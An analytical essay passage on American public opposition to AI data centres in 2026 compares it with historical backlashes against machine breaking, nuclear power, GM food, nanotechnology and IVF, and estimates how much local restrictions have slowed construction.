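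But local nuisance does not explain all the opposition. Two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. In Gallup's polling, Americans were also more opposed to a local AI data centre than to a local nuclear plant, even though a reactor is no more appealing to live near. Some opponents connect data centres with AI themselves, as on 5 October, when people gathered outside New York's City Hall to protest against both.

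Even the national figure could reflect concern about electricity bills. A data centre can raise bills for households a hundred miles away if the utility spreads the cost of new power lines and plants across all its customers. Someone that far away might therefore oppose data centres everywhere for the same reason as a neighbour does.

A better test would show everyone the same proposal but tell a random half that the computers would run AI and the other half that they would store photographs and bank records. The difference in opposition between the two groups would measure how much AI adds. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that local drawbacks start most of these disputes and that dislike of AI makes them harder to settle, because residents who think AI is bad for society have less reason to put up with the noise.

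Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes the ballot results as a sign of cross-party anger over the AI boom. That may be right, but people were voting on data centres rather than on AI itself. Other opponents were angry about public money. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, as saying that rural Texans resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

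### Protests, refusals and violence

Actions against AI itself have been more scattered. Many visual artists refuse to use it, but nothing like a general boycott has appeared, and about half of American adults were using chatbots by early 2026. The country's two largest school districts have gone further than most customers. In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Unlike the votes on data centres, these rules restrict the use of AI directly.

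Opposition to data centres had led to some violence by spring 2026, but this was far from typical. Small local groups mostly write letters, circulate petitions and speak at public meetings, while larger organisations lobby and sue. An attack's target is poor evidence of its motive, because the attacker may be angry about a particular building, the official who approved it or AI in general.

### What opposition has cost the industry

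Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of blocked and delayed data centre projects in the first half of 2026. That is equal to about 29% of the more than $690 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on buildings and equipment that year.

That percentage overstates lost construction, because developers spend the value of a project over several years and many delayed projects may still go ahead. If blocked projects made up the same share of the total as in Data Center Watch's first report (28%), they would be worth about $55 billion, or 8% of a year's spending. Even this may be too high, because a developer may propose data centres in several towns and need only one. It could also be too low, since Heatmap Pro's total for cancellations is larger.

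Most data centre projects that faced opposition in 2025 were not cancelled. Nearly 100 were contested that year and at least 25 were cancelled, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. Those 25 would have needed electricity equal to about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects American data centres to use by 2035.

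Construction has also continued to grow, reaching a record in the first half of 2026, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of the space in the main markets was vacant, so customers were taking nearly everything developers built. In *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, Industrial Info Resources accepts that the cancellations and moratoria are real but says they are "not the whole story".

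Opposition is slow to affect construction figures, however, because projects now under construction got their permits earlier. American utilities were still opening nuclear reactors in the 1980s, years after they had stopped ordering them. The cancellations of 2026 would mostly reduce the number of data centres opening in later years. CBRE already lists local approval as a constraint on construction, alongside power and fibre-optic connections. Opposition may also have changed where companies build. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in construction, though land and electricity prices could also explain that.

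### How companies and politicians have responded

President Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. He also blamed the opposition on Chinese influence. Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that this was an exaggeration.

Companies have been more conciliatory. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked politicians to write clear rules for the industry. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said developers needed to keep trying to build trust. He expected the winning candidates to pursue the moratoria they had promised, but warned that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

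Many of the politicians' proposals would make data centres more expensive or less secretive without banning them. Crowley was considering rules requiring developers to disclose their water and energy use, show that the community supports a project and keep its energy costs off other people's bills. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end data centres' sales tax exemption, which is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. Some states have restricted the confidentiality agreements that developers ask local officials to sign.

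These measures address residents' most common complaints, much as Bauer thought makers should respond to resistance. Some developers have also changed their designs. DC Blox withdrew a proposal for up to 195,000 square feet of data centre in Henrico County, Virginia, after complaints about its noise and appearance. In February 2025 it announced a single-storey building a third of that size, farther from homes and behind a self-storage facility, on land that did not need rezoning.

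## What the cases share and where AI differs

Data centres gave American opponents of AI something to vote on and to challenge in court, much as reactors did for opponents of nuclear power. The table compares all six cases. Each row covers the place with the fullest evidence, so the table doesn't show that Americans ate GM food or that the French lived with reactors.

| | Who felt threatened | Did users see a benefit? | Did a disaster come first? | Trust in those in charge | Where opponents could apply pressure | How long hostility lasted | Did opposition hold it back? |
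|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine breaking (England) | Textile workers, farm labourers | Employers did | No | Some hope in Parliament until 1812 | Workshops and farms | Open attacks, about a year at a time; anger for longer | Threshing machines, locally; factories, barely |
| Nuclear power (US) | Neighbours of plants, later a majority | Yes, but coal gave the same electricity | No | Falling | Licence hearings, courts, local officials | About four decades, on building new plants | It helped prevent a revival after orders had collapsed |
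| GM food (Europe) | Shoppers | Few did | Only an unrelated one, BSE | Low after BSE | Supermarkets, national governments | More than 20 years | Yes, except in animal feed |
| Nanotechnology (Britain, US) | Few people | Most with an opinion did | No | Seldom tested | Research funding | Never widespread | No |
| IVF (US) | People who see embryos as persons | Yes | No | Seldom tested | Research funding, courts | A minority still objects | Research funding, yes; clinics, little |
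| AI (US) | Workers, artists, parents, neighbours of data centres | Many did for themselves, fewer for society | No | Low | Permits, ballots, schools | Since 2023 and continuing | Some data centres; no visible effect on capability |

The older cases differ most clearly in whether people saw a benefit in the technology. Croppers, labourers and European shoppers saw little benefit for themselves, while most people with an opinion on nanotechnology or IVF thought it would help someone. Nuclear power fits this pattern less well, because most Americans in the 1950s expected it to bring benefits.

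A neat pattern in such a small table is weak evidence, though. If someone tossed a coin to fill in yes or no for each of the five possible explanations (threat, benefit, disaster, trust and pressure points) across the five older technologies, there would be 2⁵ = 32 ways to fill each column. Two of them would match the backlashes perfectly, one directly and one in reverse, giving each column a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect match. The chance that at least one of the five columns matched would be 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

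### Testing the three claims

According to *AI resistance*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, major technological shifts have consistently met with concern and resistance. This is true of all six cases if worry among a few people counts. If the claim is that such shifts consistently provoke a backlash, machine breaking, nuclear power and GM food in Europe support it, but nanotechnology contradicts it, as does IVF on the likelier reading of the polls. American shoppers are another exception, since they accepted the same soybeans that Europeans refused.

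Three of the five older technologies were chosen because they met a backlash and two because they escaped one, so the 60% share does not estimate how often technologies meet a backlash. Even if the five had been drawn at random, three backlashes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The two cases without a backlash can still refute the claim that every important technology meets one.

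The claim about timing needs a marker for when hostility will rise. Disasters are a poor marker, because American opinion was turning against nuclear power before Three Mile Island and the croppers turned against machines without an accident. The date of invention is also a poor marker, as the threshing machine showed. Rising capability doesn't work even for AI, because American concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 while the systems improved enormously. A more promising marker is the moment when people can no longer avoid a technology. GM soybeans reached Europe mixed with ordinary ones in 1996, Americans objected to a reactor in their own community before they objected to reactors in general, and concern about AI jumped in the months when ChatGPT was constantly in the news. But this marker has possible counterexamples and needs testing on other cases. Americans could not easily avoid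 GM soybeans either, and few people knew which sunscreens contained nanoparticles.

Nuclear power partly supports the claim that hostility passes, since most Americans now favour new plants again. But this took about four decades, and opinion followed the need for energy more than experience with reactors. IVF supports the claim only if most Americans were hostile before 1978. European hostility to GM food contradicts it. Machine breaking and nanotechnology do not test the claim, because force helped to end the first and the second never had many opponents.

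### Longer lists of resisted technologies

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma (2016) covered a much longer list of disputes, spanning about 600 years from coffee in the medieval Middle East to gene editing. He argued that economic interests often lie behind objections about health, safety and morals. TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies* gives the example of mechanical refrigeration, which alarmed the ice industry in the nineteenth century and led to a debate over whether refrigerated food was safe.

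In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), Juma says resistance is stronger when people expect the benefits to go to a small part of society and the risks to fall widely, and when they expect the risks soon and the benefits later. European GM food meets both conditions. IVF benefited a small group, but hardly anyone else thought they were at risk. Machine breaking fits only in part, because the harm fell on a few trades while cheaper cloth eventually helped millions. Juma's conditions may therefore explain broad public hostility better than they explain a revolt by a threatened minority.

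AI meets the second condition fairly well, since job losses and higher electricity bills may arrive well before the expected medical advances. The first is harder to judge. Hundreds of millions of people get some use out of AI, but far fewer make money from it. In South Korea, where the public is fairly calm about AI, Samsung employees threatened to strike in May 2026 for a larger share of the profits from the chip boom, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). They were angry about who was getting rich from AI but did not want to stop it, and they reached a deal with the company.

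Juma also described resistance that ended because the technology, or its political value, changed. Americans dismissed the first mobile phones as toys for the rich when they went on sale for $4,000 in 1983, but in Kenya entrepreneurs turned phones into a way to send money. Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years and relented when print seemed likely to strengthen them. Like Orben, Juma studied only controversies, so his cases cannot show how often new technologies provoke resistance.

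AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists several, including human cloning, fracking and gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population). In its most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

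Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger then made detailed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering, and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises his findings. Geoengineering that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Social norms seem to have strongly restrained all three technologies, especially when regulators enforced them. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something good.

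The main doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. Cooling the planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge everyone for it. AI differs greatly in this respect because developers can charge for what they make. The selection is also one-sided, since the researchers looked for cases of restraint, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a plausible case that nobody had yet investigated.

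### Has activism ever stopped a profitable technology?

Harrison, who studied the GM protests, estimated how much protesters had contributed to decisions to hold a technology back. He measured this as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. His estimates were 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt to GM approvals, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 5 to 25 for the first bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. He had spent only a few hours on each case apart from GM food, so these are informed guesses.

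Later online discussion improved the argument. One reader noticed that Harrison had first treated each outcome as certain once the protests had taken place, because it then happened. If a ban had a 60% chance without protests and a 70% chance with them, the protests added 10 percentage points, but his original method would have credited them with 40. Another reader suggested a bias in the opposite direction, in which people forget the campaign that stopped a technology early and assume the technology was never going to work.

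A third reader objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology governments considered essential to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that a 2010 law extending the lives of German reactors had been worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies, but Germany closed the reactors anyway. He accepted that AI was more important strategically. CFCs are a weaker precedent, because by the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had realised it could profit from selling substitutes. Activists have therefore helped to stop profitable technologies, at least in some countries, but those technologies had replacements that kept Germans supplied with electricity and Europeans with soybeans.

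### Where AI departs from the precedents

More than a billion people use AI, including many who dislike it. Shoppers could avoid GM food with little inconvenience, but someone who gives up AI while colleagues keep using it may fall behind at work. This pressure to keep using AI resembles that on students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else was there. Refusing to use AI is therefore a weak form of opposition, but someone who uses a chatbot can still vote against AI or oppose a data centre at the town hall.

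AI's capability also keeps changing. The GM soybean of 1999 was much the same as that of 1996, so Europeans had time to get used to it, though most did not. People who feel comfortable with a chatbot that drafts emails have not yet experienced a system that can do their whole job. New capability could also reduce hostility, because some complaints are about mistakes, and better systems make fewer of them.

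Opponents of AI have many demands, whereas the machine breakers and the GM campaigners each had a fairly narrow set. In May 2026, according to Axios, Morgan Stanley strategists found investors worried about public anger over jobs and electricity bills, and noted rising concern about misinformation and privacy. Luccioni and LaCroix mention protests in India, Britain and France, and American students who booed AI at their graduation ceremonies. No single concession could satisfy all these people, but they may also struggle to agree on what to ask for. An artist may want payment, while someone living near a data centre wants quiet and someone who fears extinction wants a halt to AI development. In 2023 Harrison doubted that protesters worried about extinction could ally with campaigners against biased algorithms, some of whom considered the talk of extinction a distraction.

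Governments also compete over AI far more than they did over GM crops. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist describes and rejects the common argument that scepticism is pointless because rivals such as Russia are already using the technology. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to override local opposition, as France did when it wanted energy independence. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for this rivalry, and countries went on building them for decades despite protests. Sweden, however, could make them by the late 1950s and formally gave up its programme in 1968. Harrison gave protesters only a little of the credit, 1 to 15 points, because Swedish leaders also found the weapons expensive and of little use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites scholars who warn against drawing lessons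 too confidently from a different technology and period.

### Harrison's conditions in late 2026

Harrison thought anti-GM campaigners won because the public already disliked the product, alarming events brought press coverage, a broad coalition formed, sympathetic politicians held office and each country could act alone. When he applied these conditions to AI in 2023, he found that the public was worried but hardly any powerful politicians favoured a pause. He considered this lack of political support the main obstacle.

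By late 2026 opponents of data centres had most of what he described. Each proposal for a new centre serves as an alarming local event, and the coalition is politically broad. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched 38 of the places that voted on data centres that November to their earlier election results, and 29 of them had backed Trump in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national pause on building AI data centres, and *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reports that people were sharing his proposal on Reddit. A dozen of the governors elected in November supported bans or moratoria.

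Opponents of AI itself are in a weaker position. The September 2026 warnings from inside the industry attracted attention but barely changed the results of the best polls. Trump opposes slowing AI down, so these opponents have no counterpart to the Green parties that sat in European governments in the late 1990s. Local action also achieves less. A country that banned a GM crop could keep it out of its fields, but residents of a county that refuses a data centre can still use models that run elsewhere. Harrison noted that when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software for getting round such blocks rose by 400%.

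### Too useful to stop?

Replying to Miller's forecast on *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, a commenter predicted that even a large backlash would not lead people to act together to slow the most advanced AI systems, because the short-term benefits would be too great. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* compared AI with nuclear power and argued that politicians will find strict rules harder to justify for AI, because a company can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later.

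Fossil fuels are the best example of how entrenchment protects a technology. Many people want to end their use, but whole economies depend on them. GM crops, by contrast, were new in Europe and easy to refuse. AI becomes more like fossil fuels as more firms build their work around it. This dependence protects existing systems better than future ones, because a halt to new models would leave people with the tools they already have.

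AI needs buildings, which local governments can refuse, and this is the reply to the argument that it is "too useful to stop". A law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centres typically do not need federal permits, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). Miklian counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them from that year. He also explains that a company's usual threat to build somewhere else works on officials who want the investment, but not on residents who oppose the project and would be delighted to see it go.

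Miklian then checked whether the restrictions prevented construction. He compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with 788 other projects. Construction had started on 16% of the first group and 47% of the second. Much of that gap exists because most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had little time to start. After adjusting for month of announcement and project size, he found that projects facing an early restriction were 8 percentage points less likely to have started, but the true difference could be anything from 17 points less likely to 2 points more likely.

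Restrictions seemed to work best where nobody had protested beforehand. Of 39 projects in counties with no recorded opposition before the restriction, only one had started construction, compared with 17 of the 71 in counties where people had already protested. Miklian had expected the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that residents often organise only after a developer has applied for permits, and a moratorium usually covers only new applications. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centres but let two projects already seeking permits continue. Independence, Missouri, exempted the Nebius project, over which two council members had lost their seats.

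The evidence from cancellations is no clearer. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%). But ten of the 24 cancellations came before the restriction, so the restriction cannot have caused them.

These local victories are small compared with the industry's plans. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, cite a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis that American data centres may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, with nearly half already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, about 2% of the forecast addition.

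By a simple calculation, opponents would have to block a large share of computing capacity to slow AI down noticeably. Suppose that capacity would otherwise double every year, and that opponents always keep it a tenth lower than it would have been. The industry would then reach any given level about eight weeks late (log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 years). To delay it by a full year, they would have to block half. The real delay could be shorter if companies built abroad or used their computers more efficiently, and longer if the lost sites had the best power supply.

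That arithmetic supports Huq's call, in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), for opponents to look beyond their own towns. State governments already have more leverage than councils. Davis and Olson report that the audit Governor Abbott ordered in Texas is adding months to the wait for a grid connection, and it applies to projects across the state's grid.

Local governments also seem to be adopting fewer moratoriums than they did in the summer. Researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia reviewed 73 moratoriums from June 2026, 66 from July, 57 from August and 28 from September, according to Hunter. The most common length is one year, so many will expire in the summer of 2027, when councils will have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or let developers apply again.
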